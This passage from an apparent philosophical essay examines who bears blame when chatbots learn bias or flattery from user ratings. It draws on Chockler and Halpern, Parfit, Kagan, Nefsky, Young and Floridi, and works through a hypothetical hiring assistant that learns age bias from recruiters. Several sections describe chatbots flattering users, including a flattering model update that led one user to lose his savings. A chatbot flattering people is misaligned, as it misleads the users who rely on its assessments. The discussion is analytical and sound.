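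Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure for such cases. They ask how many other facts would have to change before this one became decisive. If the smallest such number is *k*, the degree of responsibility is

1/(*k* + 1).

Their example is an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. If five voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining supporters could have reversed it. Each voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six supporters has a degree of 1.

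One of A's ratings becomes decisive only if 19,999 others switch to B. A would then have 500,001 ratings to B's 499,999, and one more switch would end A's majority. Each of A's ratings therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/20,000.

The Shapley value gives a third answer. If B's ratings are held fixed and A's are added in a random order, only the rating that takes A past 480,000 changes the outcome. Each of A's 520,000 ratings is equally likely to be that one, so each has a value of 1/520,000. The table also shows the same measures for a vote of 52 to 48.

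| Measure | One rating for A, 520,000 to 480,000 | Total for all of A's ratings | One rating for A, 52 to 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/20,000 | 26 | 1/2 |
| Shapley share | 1/520,000 | 1 | 1/52 |

All of these are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out tests whether the outcome would have been different without this rating, the degree of responsibility measures how close the rating came to being decisive, and the Shapley value divides the whole outcome into shares. Du and Chen (2026), who use Chockler and Halpern's measure in *Audita*, stress that degrees of responsibility are not shares and need not add up to one. Anyone who used them to divide the compensation owed by A's raters would collect 26 times the damage.

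The Shapley value also depends on which users the calculation includes. If it also puts B's ratings in the random order instead of holding them fixed, each rating for A gets about 1/40,000 and each rating for B gets about −1/40,000. The records don't determine which version is right.

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the degree of responsibility broadly matches how people assign responsibility. But this measure assumes full knowledge of the facts, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations a person considered possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Neither measure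 accounts for intentions or what else the person could have done, so neither can determine whether an effect of zero excuses a user.

### When tracing can work

Harm can be traced more easily when a few contributors account for much of the difference. Suppose 40,001 of A's ratings came from one coordinated campaign. Without them, A would have 479,999 ratings and lose to B by one. The campaign decided the outcome, though no single member did, and the developer can test this by removing all the campaign's ratings and retraining once.

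Coordination may also leave traces, such as many similar ratings from related accounts in a short time. Within two days, Microsoft blamed a coordinated group of users for Tay's offensive tweets. But similar ratings don't prove coordination, since people who liked OpenAI's flattering model also gave it similar ratings without coordinating. An account also doesn't always represent a single person.

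Very heavy users are another exception. If 52 ratings favour A and 48 favour B, and one person supplied five of the 52, removing those five reverses the result. Ghorbani and Zou's method can value a whole set of examples together, so a developer can measure the effect of everything one account contributed. They valued the data from 22 British health centres this way, using patient records to predict disease. The Nottingham centre's data had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer, probably because age, the strongest predictor elsewhere, hardly differed there between patients who developed the disease and those who didn't.

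This example also shows why harm is easier to trace in rare topics and in languages with few users. The percentages are the same as in the vote of a million, but one rating's degree of responsibility is 1/2 instead of 1/20,000. Early ratings matter even more, like the approval that kept the system on phrasing A. But a reward model may score answers on a rare topic mainly by what it learned from common ones, so the ratings that shaped those answers could have come from people who never discussed the topic.

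The users whose feedback led to the harm can also be its victims. In the therapy experiments by Williams and colleagues, the ratings that trained the model to encourage harmful plans would be comparatively easy to trace because they came from a small, recognisable group of simulated users, but those users also received the harmful advice.

### The privacy cost of good records

To trace a bias to particular people, a company would have to record who gave each rating, which version of the model wrote the answer, whether the rating passed the filters and entered the sample, and when the model trained on it. It would also need the old models and enough detail to repeat the training. Du and Chen describe what records need to hold up in a dispute, though they write about fleets of machines controlled by AI systems. Ordinary debugging logs don't establish who made an entry, what order the entries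 came in, or whether any are missing. In Du and Chen's design, the author of each message signs it and lists the earlier messages it acts on, and later tampering is detectable. An exact replay also requires fixed model weights and controlled randomness. Without these, the evidence is only statistical.

Keeping such a record of chatbot users would be very intrusive. The conversations stored with the ratings may be about an illness, a marriage or a crime. Keeping them linked to names for years would expose users to leaks and to demands from courts or governments, and could discourage them from giving honest feedback. Even if numbers replace the names, what a person writes may be enough to identify them. This risk is greatest on rare topics, which are also where tracing works best.

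Sharing the results could also put privacy at risk. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, cites an argument that privacy is hard to maintain when calculating Shapley values. One person's value depends on everyone else's data, so users could not check their own values without seeing other people's ratings.

Most of the practical benefit of tracing harm to users doesn't require their names. A developer can use temporary account numbers to remove all the ratings from one account, one week or one suspicious cluster, then delete the link between those numbers and the accounts once a version has passed its tests. While the link exists, the developer could catch a coordinated campaign or an extremely heavy user. The developer could not identify the people whose early ratings set the direction of a feedback loop many versions ago without keeping everyone's records for as long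 as the loop runs. When the bias comes from a slight preference among ordinary users, those records would identify 520,000 people, none of whom made a difference alone.

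## Is a user to blame for feedback that made no noticeable difference?

Lena asks a chatbot about her plan to open a bakery. It calls the plan brilliant, and she gives the answer a thumbs-up. Many other people reward similar answers, and the next version flatters everyone. One of its users, Tom, puts his savings into a hopeless business, which he wouldn't have done if it had given him a candid answer. The new version would have been more candid without all those ratings, but removing only Lena's would have made no noticeable difference.

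Philosophers discuss the same puzzle in cases of voting, pollution and shopping. In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, Gunnemyr (2021) defines a collective harm case as one in which things get worse if enough people act in a certain way, although no single act makes a difference. Whether Lena had a reason not to press the button is a separate question from whether anyone may blame her for pressing it, because people sometimes have reasons they couldn't have known about.

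### The harmless torturers

*Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan, 2021) summarises the best-known example, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each give a different victim a thousand tiny electric shocks, which together cause agony. In a second version, each torturer gives one shock to each of the thousand victims. Every victim still receives a thousand shocks and suffers agony, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit held that these "Harmless Torturers" act just as wrongly as those in the first version.

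He considered two explanations. Pain may get worse by amounts too small to notice, in which case each torturer adds a little to the suffering of a thousand people. Alternatively, each torturer acts wrongly because his act is one of a set of acts that together cause great suffering. On the second explanation, Lena could have acted wrongly even if her rating had no effect of its own, but we need a rule for deciding which acts belong to the set. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, argues that an act belongs because of its causal connection to the harm. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, both shots belong, although neither was necessary. By this rule, Lena's thumbs-up belongs to the set if it pushed the reward model towards flattery, while a thumbs-up for a correct bread recipe probably doesn't belong.

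Parfit later gave up the appeal to sets. In a draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he argued that the effects of single acts are enough. He imagined a torturer's nephew who presses a button on a day when the machines have already been half-primed by lightning rather than by the other torturers. The victims suffer the same extra shock either way, so Parfit thought the moral objection was the same too. Similarly, our judgement of Lena shouldn't depend on whether the flattery she added to came from other users or from the chatbot's original training.

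McMahan agrees that acting together is not what matters, and gives weight to how badly each victim suffers. He compares the Harmless Torturers with a thousand people who each give a barely noticeable shock to a different thousand victims, so that no victim receives more than one. Each of these people causes as much total pain as a Harmless Torturer does, but McMahan judges their acts less wrong because nobody ends up in agony. Some feedback-loop biases are similarly mild. A chatbot's habit of mentioning goblins may irritate millions of people without seriously harming any of them, whereas flattery can cost Tom his savings.

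Lena still differs from a torturer, who adds to the suffering knowingly and on purpose. Parfit saw that torturers were a poor example for questions of blame, because there are other reasons to blame them. He suggested replacing them with drivers in a city like Los Angeles who fail to repair the purifiers on their exhausts. The drivers don't want to hurt anyone, and none of them makes a perceptible difference to the air. They are much more like Lena, except that most drivers know exhaust fumes are harmful.

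### The chance of tipping the balance

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that even a small chance of making a difference can be enough to condemn an act. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, and each order means that 25 more chickens suffer on a factory farm. The expected effect of one purchase is therefore

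1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken,

the same as if the butcher ordered a new chicken for every customer.

More precisely, a purchase matters only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. If the butcher sells 67 chickens, any one customer could have stayed at home without changing the order. Kagan accepts that someone who knew there would be 66 other sales could buy a chicken without adding to the suffering, but customers hardly ever know this.

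To apply the argument to ratings, suppose that for every 10,000 thumbs-up that flattering answers receive, the developer makes the chatbot slightly more flattering, and that each such change leads 100 people into a bad decision. Lena's rating has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a change, so it causes 0.01 bad decisions on average. Pressing the button brings her almost no benefit, so by this argument she shouldn't press it unless her rating also does some good.

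Budolfson (2018) replies in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people often know enough to rule out such a chance. He imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If sales ever exceeded 18,000, the man would print 25,000 the next month. Reasoning like Kagan's would give each purchase about a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering 5,000 extra shirts, or one extra shirt on average. But sales never come near 18,000, so the expected effect of a purchase is almost zero. Budolfson argues that real supply chains also usually have enough slack to absorb one customer's decision.

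Whether Lena is to blame depends partly on what she knows. Suppose the developer adopts whichever phrasing, flattering or candid, gets more support from users, and a million other people rate independently. Lena's rating affects the outcome only if the others split evenly.

| What Lena knows about the other raters | Chance that her rating decides |
|---|---|
| Each has a 50% chance of favouring flattery | 1 in 1,250 |
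| The chance is somewhere from 40% to 60%, with every value equally likely | 1 in 200,000 |
| Each has a 52% chance of favouring flattery | Less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰ |

If flattery would ruin 1,000 people, Lena's rating ruins 0.8 people on average in the first case and 0.005 in the second. In the third, the expected harm is practically zero, as Budolfson would predict. Companies don't generally publish running totals of their ratings, so Lena doesn't know the count, which supports Kagan's argument. But if she suspects that most people enjoy compliments, she should expect a clear majority for flattery, which makes her rating much less likely to affect the outcome.

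However, training usually differs from a vote, because a reward model responds to ratings by degrees. Suppose that flattery's share of the chatbot's answers matches its share of a million ratings, 520,000 of which favour it. Removing one of those 520,000 means about 48 fewer flattering answers in every 100 million. If one flattering answer in a million does serious harm, Lena's rating is responsible for about 0.00005 serious harms on average across those 100 million answers, so roughly 20,000 ratings like hers would produce one. Her rating may still make no difference, because a filter may discard it or a safety test may block the new version, but it has some expected effect even when no threshold is close.

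Philosopher Julia Nefsky doubts that expected effects matter this much morally. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports her point that such cases involve either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a tiny one. With these invented numbers, Lena has a slight reason to think before she clicks, but an expected 0.00005 serious harms could hardly justify blaming her for what happened to Tom.

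Kagan also argues that a case like the Harmless Torturers is impossible. The victim says he isn't in pain when no switches are on, and says he is when all of them are on. Some single switch must therefore change his answer, so at least one switch makes a perceptible difference. Budolfson credits Nefsky with important objections to the claim that all such cases contain thresholds. The puzzle of the heap raises the same difficulty, because no single grain of sand seems to turn a few grains into a heap. The dispute matters for harms that build up gradually in people's minds, such as a stereotype that each answer reinforces a little.

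### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own solution drops the assumption that an act must make a difference to matter. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) uses another of Parfit's examples. Ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert, and ten thousand people can each add a pint of water to a cart that will supply them. One pint gives each man one extra drop, which seems too little to feel. Nefsky holds that adding a pint can still help relieve the men's thirst, because it can be part of the progress towards that outcome.

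Not every causal contribution helps. *Featured Philosop-her* (Nefsky, 2016) distinguishes contributions that make progress from superfluous ones. Nefsky's later paper illustrates the difference with two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. One passer-by has a five-dollar bill, another has a ten-dollar bill, and a third has only a quarter. Together the bills buy three bars, and adding the quarter doesn't buy a fourth. The quarter would add to the money in the machine but couldn't help the hikers.

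Lena's thumbs-up is like a pint of water if the developer trains on it and other people's ratings could still push the next version either way. It is like the quarter if a filter removes it or the developer has already decided how that version will behave. Nefsky similarly distinguishes "open" cases, in which the outcome still depends on what people do, from "closed" ones, in which it doesn't. An entrenched bias is still open, though it may look closed, as long as enough thumbs-down could reverse it. In that case, Lena has a reason to mark flattery down, and not only to avoid rewarding it, because her rating could help make the chatbot more candid.

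This account fits ordinary feedback better than the search for a decisive rating does. But it is mainly about reasons for acting, and it doesn't establish how much blame a person deserves for ignoring a reason she may not have noticed.

### Complicity

In his book *Complicity* (2000), Chris Kutz bases responsibility on what a person intends to take part in. As Nefsky presents his view, someone participates in a collective action if she acts with a "participatory intention", meaning that she intends to do her part in a joint project. She can then see the result as partly her doing, even if it would have happened without her.

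The view works well for people who coordinate their feedback. Suppose members of an online forum agree to reward every racist answer a chatbot gives. Each of them intends to help corrupt the chatbot, and none can excuse himself by saying that the others would have corrupted it without him. Microsoft's description of the attack on Tay fits this pattern. Parfit reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to participation. If two gunmen agree that both will shoot, each man's agreement makes the other's shot more likely, so each has made a difference before anyone fires.

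Lena has no such plan. She doesn't know the other people who gave a thumbs-up, and she isn't trying to make the chatbot flatter Tom. At most, she and the developer share the project of improving the chatbot, and she would probably object if she learned that her rating had made it worse.

Nefsky discusses a broader view, from Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren, that requires no particular intention. On this view, a person participates in a harm if she adds to the quantity that causes it, such as greenhouse gases in the atmosphere or, in Lena's case, ratings that favour flattery. Nefsky objects that this includes too many people. In her example, villains are flooding a canal to drown a man who can't swim. A rescuer who jumps in raises the water level very slightly, but surely doesn't take part in the drowning. Users who reward a chatbot for agreeing with them when they are right are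 in a somewhat similar position, because a reward model may learn from their ratings that agreement is good in itself. Unlike the rescuer, they may make things worse, but their feedback was accurate and they had no reason to expect the result.

Nefsky also doubts that participation can explain why people should act when their acts seem useless. Saying that Lena would be "doing her part" doesn't explain why she should bother to mark flattery down, unless marking it down could help. If doing her part only means expressing disapproval, she could do that just as well by complaining to a friend.

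### What users know and control

A person is normally to blame only if she knew, or should have known, what she was doing and could reasonably have done something else. Parfit likewise held that blame depends on what people had reason to believe when they acted, even if their acts turned out badly.

Lena may not realise that the praise is undeserved, since she went to the chatbot to find out whether her plan was any good. Even if she suspects flattery, she would also have to foresee that many similar ratings could make the next version worse and that the developer would fail to correct for them. OpenAI released its flattering update in April 2025 even though it had expert testers and A/B test data. A user who has seen one answer is much less able to predict the result. The publicity about that update has made the risk easier to foresee, at least for people who followed the news.

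Anthropic and OpenAI tell users on their help pages that ratings can be used in training. OpenAI lets people with personal ChatGPT accounts opt out of having their conversations used for training, but the opt-out doesn't cover conversations they rate. Someone who has opted out and never read about this exception could reasonably believe that she contributes nothing to training.

*How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) cites a review of six large AI companies' privacy policies that found them inadequate and criticised their approach to consent. Even under a clear policy, a user who agrees that a company may train on her conversation has not agreed to take responsibility for what the company teaches its chatbot with it.

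Users have much more control over explicit signals than over implicit ones. Lena can easily leave the thumbs-up button alone. But some developers also learn from whether people reply within ten minutes, rephrase a question or keep a suggested edit, and she can't use a chatbot normally without giving such signals. She can only opt out, if the service allows it, or stop using the product. She doesn't control how much weight the developer gives to either kind of signal or what it combines them with.

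The meaning of a thumbs-up is also unclear. Lena might mean that the answer was correct, that it cheered her up, or that she would like more answers like it. None of these implies that the chatbot should give Tom the same kind of answer. If Lena is asked whether she liked the answer, an honest yes is a true report about her, and the developer makes the further judgement that what pleased her is good for other people. Someone who presses a button labelled "good response" is judging the answer itself, so her feedback is misleading if she knows the answer is false. Most interfaces do not make clear how much users are vouching for, which weakens the case for treating every rating as an endorsement.

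### Careless, prejudiced and malicious users

A chatbot writes a funny story about a hospital where every doctor is a man and every nurse is a woman. Three users give the story a thumbs-up for different reasons.

One user enjoys the chatbot's jokes and doesn't notice the stereotype about nurses. She is careless at worst. It is reasonable to ask her to read more attentively, especially if she rates many answers, but she had little reason to expect that a click on a joke would affect how the chatbot portrays nurses. The chatbot may also have made her less likely to notice the stereotype. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people who worked with a biased system picked up its bias and underestimated how much it had influenced them.

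Another user likes the story because he thinks women shouldn't be doctors. Others can criticise him for that attitude whether or not the developer trains on his rating, but holding him responsible for the next version's stereotypes needs further justification. If he doesn't know that ratings affect other people's answers, his thumbs-up reveals his prejudice but doesn't show that he meant to spread it. His case is more serious if he knows how ratings work and hopes other readers will see more such stories.

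The malicious user has opened 50 accounts to try to make the chatbot sexist. He therefore satisfies the knowledge condition, and with so many ratings he may make a measurable difference on a rare topic. If a filter catches all 50 accounts, however, his attempt fails. Parfit describes two views of such failures. On what he calls the Causal View, blame depends partly on how much harm a person did, so the filter reduces this man's guilt. On the Kantian View, only what he intended and tried to do counts, so he is as guilty as someone whose ratings got through. Parfit preferred the Kantian View because it seems unfair for guilt to depend on luck, although he doubted that anyone truly deserves punishment.

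The Kantian View also suits a system in which chance decides so much. Developers filter and sample their data, so when two users give the same rating for the same reasons, one may influence the next version while the other doesn't. It would be odd to blame only the user whose rating happened to enter the sample. A careless user is therefore as much at fault if her rating had no effect as if it had a small one, but the harm done by hundreds of thousands of other ratings doesn't add to her fault.

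### Do consumers have a duty to steer AI?

Even if ordinary users deserve little blame for past ratings, they may have some responsibility for what they do next. One argument, adapted from debates about climate change, is that the future of AI depends partly on what many people buy, use and reward, so those who can help steer it without undue burden should do so. Users can report a stereotyped answer, mark down flattery, or choose a product whose developer handles feedback carefully. If only experts and companies took part, the groups most exposed to a bias would have less say in correcting it.

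Maitra and colleagues object that stressing individual duties shifts the burden from companies to users. For example, ChatGPT warns that it can make mistakes and tells users to check important information, which leaves the checking to people who are using a confident and persuasive product. They also cite research on climate debates in which talk of personal responsibility crowded out talk of political action, because public attention is limited. They complain that companies and governments use individual responsibility as a reason to do less, but they don't excuse individual misuse or deny that users have some responsibility.

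A duty to rate honestly doesn't logically reduce a developer's duty to test its chatbot, so the two positions can both be right. In practice, one might still distract from the other, but the evidence Maitra and colleagues cite for this comes from climate politics rather than user feedback. The argument for consumer duties is also limited, because it makes little sense to hold people responsible for what they can't influence, and users can choose only which signals to give. That supports a modest duty not to reward answers they know to be false or demeaning, but not an expectation that Lena predict how a company will combine her thumbs-up with a million others.

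## How should responsibility be divided among users, developers and deployers?

If Lena deserves little blame for Tom's lost savings, either someone else is responsible or nobody is. It can seem plausible that nobody is, because many people contributed to the chatbot's flattery and perhaps none of them could have predicted it.

### Many hands

Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) describes the problem of many hands in government, where many officials contribute to each decision in different ways. Thompson preferred to ask what each official caused and what each chose, because he thought that the usual responses, blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the whole group, distort the idea of responsibility. Officials can offer excuses about what they caused or what they chose, and so can the people who shape a chatbot. For example, a user can say that her rating changed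 nothing, and an engineer can say that he never meant the model to flatter anyone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) illustrates the difficulty of dividing responsibility with the case of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The software had errors, testing was inadequate, the interface was poor, and one operator had got used to ignoring the machine's many error messages. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any one person, since each failing might have done no harm without the others.

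Cooper and colleagues recall Helen Nissenbaum's observation that the most visible cause of a mishap is often not where anyone made the decision. In a feedback loop, users' ratings are easy to point to, but the developer decided to train on them. Machine learning also spreads responsibility across more people, because different teams collect the data, choose the model, tune it and monitor it, and they may start from a model that another company built. Cooper and colleagues also warn that when users take part in building a system, others can shift the blame to them, even if they are the ones who were harmed. Training on feedback makes every user a participant in this sense.

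### The responsibility gap

Assigning responsibility would be hard even if one person had built the whole system, because a system that learns is difficult to predict. People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that this is unfair when the machine learns, because its makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

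Matthias's argument relies on knowledge and control, the same conditions that helped to excuse Lena. But the developer didn't need to predict the particular sentence that misled Tom to be responsible for it. The developer chose to let the chatbot learn from its users, and chose the signals, the weight each would carry, and the tests a new version had to pass. It could also restore the old version if something went wrong. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a park is responsible if it bites, even if she couldn't have predicted whom. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) lists several philosophers who take this side. Some want designers to answer for their tools, others include the people who supervise and deploy them, and a few doubt that there is a responsibility gap, because moral practices can adapt to new technology.

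Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse as a risk becomes better known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm when such programs were new, and it copied itself much faster than he had expected. Whether he was negligent is debatable, but nobody would accept the same excuse today. After Tay and the GPT-4o update, a developer can hardly claim that nobody had thought a chatbot might learn bad behavior from users' reactions.

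Developers cannot foresee every problem. OpenAI, for example, could not reasonably have foreseen the goblins. In a case like that there may be nobody to blame, but the developer still has a duty to repair the model. Matthias now seems less concerned with prediction than with power. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he argued that nobody can close the responsibility gap without confronting the biggest technology firms and wealthy people who can disregard the rules.

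### A hiring assistant

If there are people to hold responsible, the next question is how to divide responsibility among them. The rival proposals are easiest to compare by applying them all to one hypothetical case.

A developer sells an assistant that ranks job applicants. A hundred employers use it, and each has 20 recruiters who give its recommendations a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The recruiters approve of 52% of younger applicants and 48% of equally good older ones, and most are unaware of the difference. Every month the developer retrains the assistant on their ratings, but it never compares the rankings by age. Within a year the assistant ranks applicants over 50 well below younger ones who are no better. Ruth, a 57-year-old accountant who has never used the assistant, applies to one of the employers, ranks too low for an interview, and loses £30,000 in earnings before she finds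 another job.

Here, the recruiters are the users and contributors, and the employers are the deployers. Without outside intervention, the error is likely to last, because hiring software learns mainly about the people an employer hires. Mühlhoff (2025), in *The Ethics of AI*, points out that a bad hire also costs the employer more than missing a good applicant it never met, so the employer has less reason to look for mistakes like the one Ruth suffered.

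### Shares in proportion to causal contribution

One proposal is to hold each party responsible in proportion to how much of the bias it caused. This seems fair, because nobody has to answer for what others did, and it respects Thompson's demand to look at what each person caused.

Suppose Ruth would have got the job if any one of three things had been different: the recruiters' ratings, the developer's training on them, or the employer's reliance on the ranking. The Shapley method would assign a third of the responsibility to each. The developer and the employer would each owe Ruth £10,000, and the 2,000 recruiters would owe her £10,000 between them, or £5 each.

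The shares depend too much on how we count the parties. If another company had supplied the assistant's language model, and the assistant couldn't have worked without it, there would be four necessary contributions instead of three. Each would be worth £7,500, and each recruiter would owe £3.75, although no recruiter had done anything differently. Dividing the bill equally by head would be worse, because the developer would then be one of 2,002 parties and owe about £15.

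Mühlhoff has a deeper objection to sums of this kind. He argues that users' behaviour makes a system possible, but that each user doesn't cause a separate part of it. Users respond to each other and to the system, as people in a crowd do, so their combined effect is greater than the sum of their individual effects. Shares can still be calculated, since Shapley values add up to the total even when causes interact. But his argument suggests that these shares are a bookkeeping convention and that no £5 portion of the harm belongs to any particular recruiter.

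Conventions can be useful. Business partners often split a loss by a rule that doesn't reflect anyone's exact contribution, because they prefer that to an endless argument. But the recruiters never agreed to a rule, as business partners do. Dividing responsibility by causal share also leaves out conduct, so a recruiter who marks down older applicants out of contempt owes the same £5 as one who rated honestly and never noticed the bias.

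### Full responsibility for everyone

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, starts from the same puzzle but refuses to divide the responsibility. Floridi (2012) argued in *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* that acts too slight to be good or bad by themselves can add up to something clearly good or clearly harmful. One of his examples is a credit card that sent Oxfam 25p for every £100 a customer spent. Buying groceries with it was not in itself an act of charity, but the Co-operative Bank's Oxfam cards raised £3 million between 1994 and 2007.

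In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) explains why ordinary ethics tends to miss such harms. If Alice means to do one thing and Bob another, and their acts together cause a third, it doesn't follow that either meant the third. If we judge only by intentions, we will therefore find nobody responsible for it. Floridi proposes to begin with whoever was harmed and work backwards, and he adapts three ideas to do so.

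Floridi bases his account of shared responsibility on back propagation, a method of training neural networks that compares a network's output with the desired one and passes the error backwards to correct each connection. He treats a group of people and machines as such a network. Someone identifies the harmful outcome and the network that caused it, then assigns every member full responsibility by default. The members correct their behaviour, and the cycle repeats until the outcome is acceptable. The analogy is loose, because back propagation corrects each connection according to its own effect on the error, so a faithful version would give the members unequal responsibility.

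Strict liability is a legal rule under which someone must answer for damage without proof of fault. It often applies to keepers of animals and makers of defective products. Floridi borrows the idea without the legal consequences, so a person can be responsible in his sense and face no penalty.

If all the members of a network know in advance that they will all be responsible, they have a reason to restrain themselves and each other. A public announcement can make this common knowledge, which in logic means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

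Two Dutch court cases show when the default applies and when it doesn't. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side. When a third joined them, the Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that all three were fully responsible, because any of them could easily have fixed the problem. On the river Merwede, the rules allowed three boats to moor side by side. When a fourth tied up, the court ruled in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move. Floridi also excuses anyone who can show that they took no part.

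Under Floridi's theory, each recruiter, the developer and the employer are by default fully responsible for what happened to Ruth. Mühlhoff directs his objection about adding up contributions at this theory, but it applies better to proportional shares, because Floridi assigns everyone full responsibility without adding up contributions.

A more natural complaint is that this is unfair to a recruiter who meant no harm. Floridi accepts that some responsibility is a matter of bad luck, but he replies that the public announcement makes up for much of the unfairness and that the purpose is to prevent harm rather than to punish. But a warning beside the rating button would help only people who are free to act on it. Floridi observes that a successful executive can risk defying a boss and a young employee often can't. A junior recruiter whose employer requires ratings is in the same position as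 the young employee.

Floridi also worries that full responsibility would make people too cautious, so that careful people would withdraw while careless ones carried on. He thinks this is tolerable as long as the overall outcome improves, but in a feedback loop it might not, because if conscientious recruiters stopped rating applicants, the assistant would learn from the less careful ones who remained. He proposes adjusting responsibility to each party's ability to avoid the harm. His example is two cyclists, chained together on their way to a locksmith, who can't separate when a third joins them. With that adjustment, the recruiters look more like the three moored boats, and most of the responsibility moves to the developer.

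### Duties to change an unjust system

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that the search for a culprit often fails because ordinary, permitted behaviour can produce injustice. Mühlhoff recounts her example of housing, in which landlords, estate agents, tenants and buyers pursue their own goals, mostly within the accepted rules, and together make decent homes unaffordable for poorer people.

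In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young proposed a "social connection model" for such cases, in which everyone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to change them, whether or not they did anything wrong. The responsibility concerns the future, and people can usually meet it only by acting with others. What each person should do depends on their power over the process, the privilege they enjoy because of it, their interest in changing it, and their collective ability, meaning how easily they can act through an existing group.

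In the hiring case, the developer has the most power because it can change how the assistant learns. The employers have the privilege of cheap screening and some power, since they could buy from a competitor. Individual recruiters have little power, but a professional association would give them collective ability. Older applicants like Ruth have the greatest interest in change.

Many readers will find Ruth's inclusion the hardest part of the model to accept, because it gives work to the person the system has wronged. Young would answer that sharing this responsibility implies no fault. Victims also understand the injustice better than others do, and a campaign that ignored them could easily choose the wrong remedy.

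A more serious weakness is that duties about the future do not compensate Ruth for her £30,000. They also seem too lenient on a developer that never tested its rankings by age and now owes only a promise to do better. But Young kept ordinary blame for people whose wrongdoing we can identify, and added her model for harms that blame does not explain. Here we would need both, along with some other principle to decide what the developer did wrong.

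### Users as working parts

Mühlhoff builds on Young but focuses on users. He argues that much of today's AI runs on human behaviour that companies capture as data, which makes users working parts of these systems and "unwitting accomplices" in what the systems do. The hiring assistant, for example, needs the ratings of its 2,000 recruiters as much as it needs its servers.

Mühlhoff describes users as a "serial collectivity", a term Young coined, drawing on Jean-Paul Sartre. They behave in parallel but share no purpose, and each regards her own behaviour as private. The recruiters fit this description because each rates applicants to get through the working day, and none thinks of herself as one of 2,000 people training a machine. Mühlhoff thinks it makes no sense to work out any one user's responsibility. In his view, users have a joint responsibility to become a group that knows what it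 is doing, and to press for strong regulation of the companies that profit from their data.

This differs from Young's view, which mainly concerned citizens keeping watch over public institutions. Here private companies hold the power, and users' own habits help create it, so users need to watch their own habits as well as the companies.

Mühlhoff anticipates that developers could try to avoid responsibility by arguing that everyone is an accomplice. He rejects policies that make individual consumers responsible for the problem, and also the idea that users can leave everything to politicians. In the conclusion of his book, the *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, he refuses to blame victims or to absolve perpetrators whose individual contributions look marginal. He also gives people different tasks in different roles. Users should recognise what their combined habits make possible,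 voters should see the need for regulation, and politicians should learn enough about the business of AI to regulate it.

Mühlhoff's account fits the recruiters less well than it fits people who use free services at home. Mühlhoff thinks that a widespread sense of entitlement to convenient services keeps users supplying data, but recruiters use the assistant because their employer bought it. A political movement may also take years, and Mühlhoff offers little guidance to whoever must decide in the meantime whether to release next month's version.

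### Responsibility by role and control

The remaining proposal bases each party's responsibility on what it is in a position to know and do. A numerical example shows its main advantage. Suppose each recruiter rates 50 older and 50 younger applicants, who are equally good, and a typical recruiter approves 24 of the older applicants and 26 of the younger ones. With so few ratings, chance alone commonly produces a gap of about ten percentage points, so she can't tell from her own record that she has a four-point bias.

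| Who looks at the ratings | Ratings per age group | Typical gap from chance alone | Can they detect a four-point bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recruiter | 50 | 10 points | No |
| One employer, with 20 recruiters | 1,000 | 2.2 points | Only as a hint |
| The developer | 100,000 | 0.2 points | Easily |

Only the developer can see the bias clearly, and the developer is best placed to remove it. It can change how much the ratings count, test each version on pairs of CVs that differ only in age, delay a release or restore an earlier version. The employer has less control, but it decides how much to rely on the ranking. It could interview a few low-ranked applicants every month to find people like Ruth. A recruiter controls little beyond her own ratings.

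Cooper and colleagues give a similar reason for holding those best placed to prevent a harm strictly liable for it. Without strict liability, victims bear the harm as if it were bad luck when so many people are involved that fault is hard to prove. Liability also gives the people with control a reason to take exceptional care. There is a similar moral argument. Even if no reasonable test would have revealed the bias, it is fairer for the developer to bear the loss than for Ruth to, because the developer chose to profit from learning on ratings and she didn't.

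A user's role has duties too, which answers the objection that this division of responsibility lets badly behaved users off too lightly. A recruiter who deliberately marks down older applicants is dishonest in the one task she controls, and others may blame her for it even if the developer should have filtered out her ratings.

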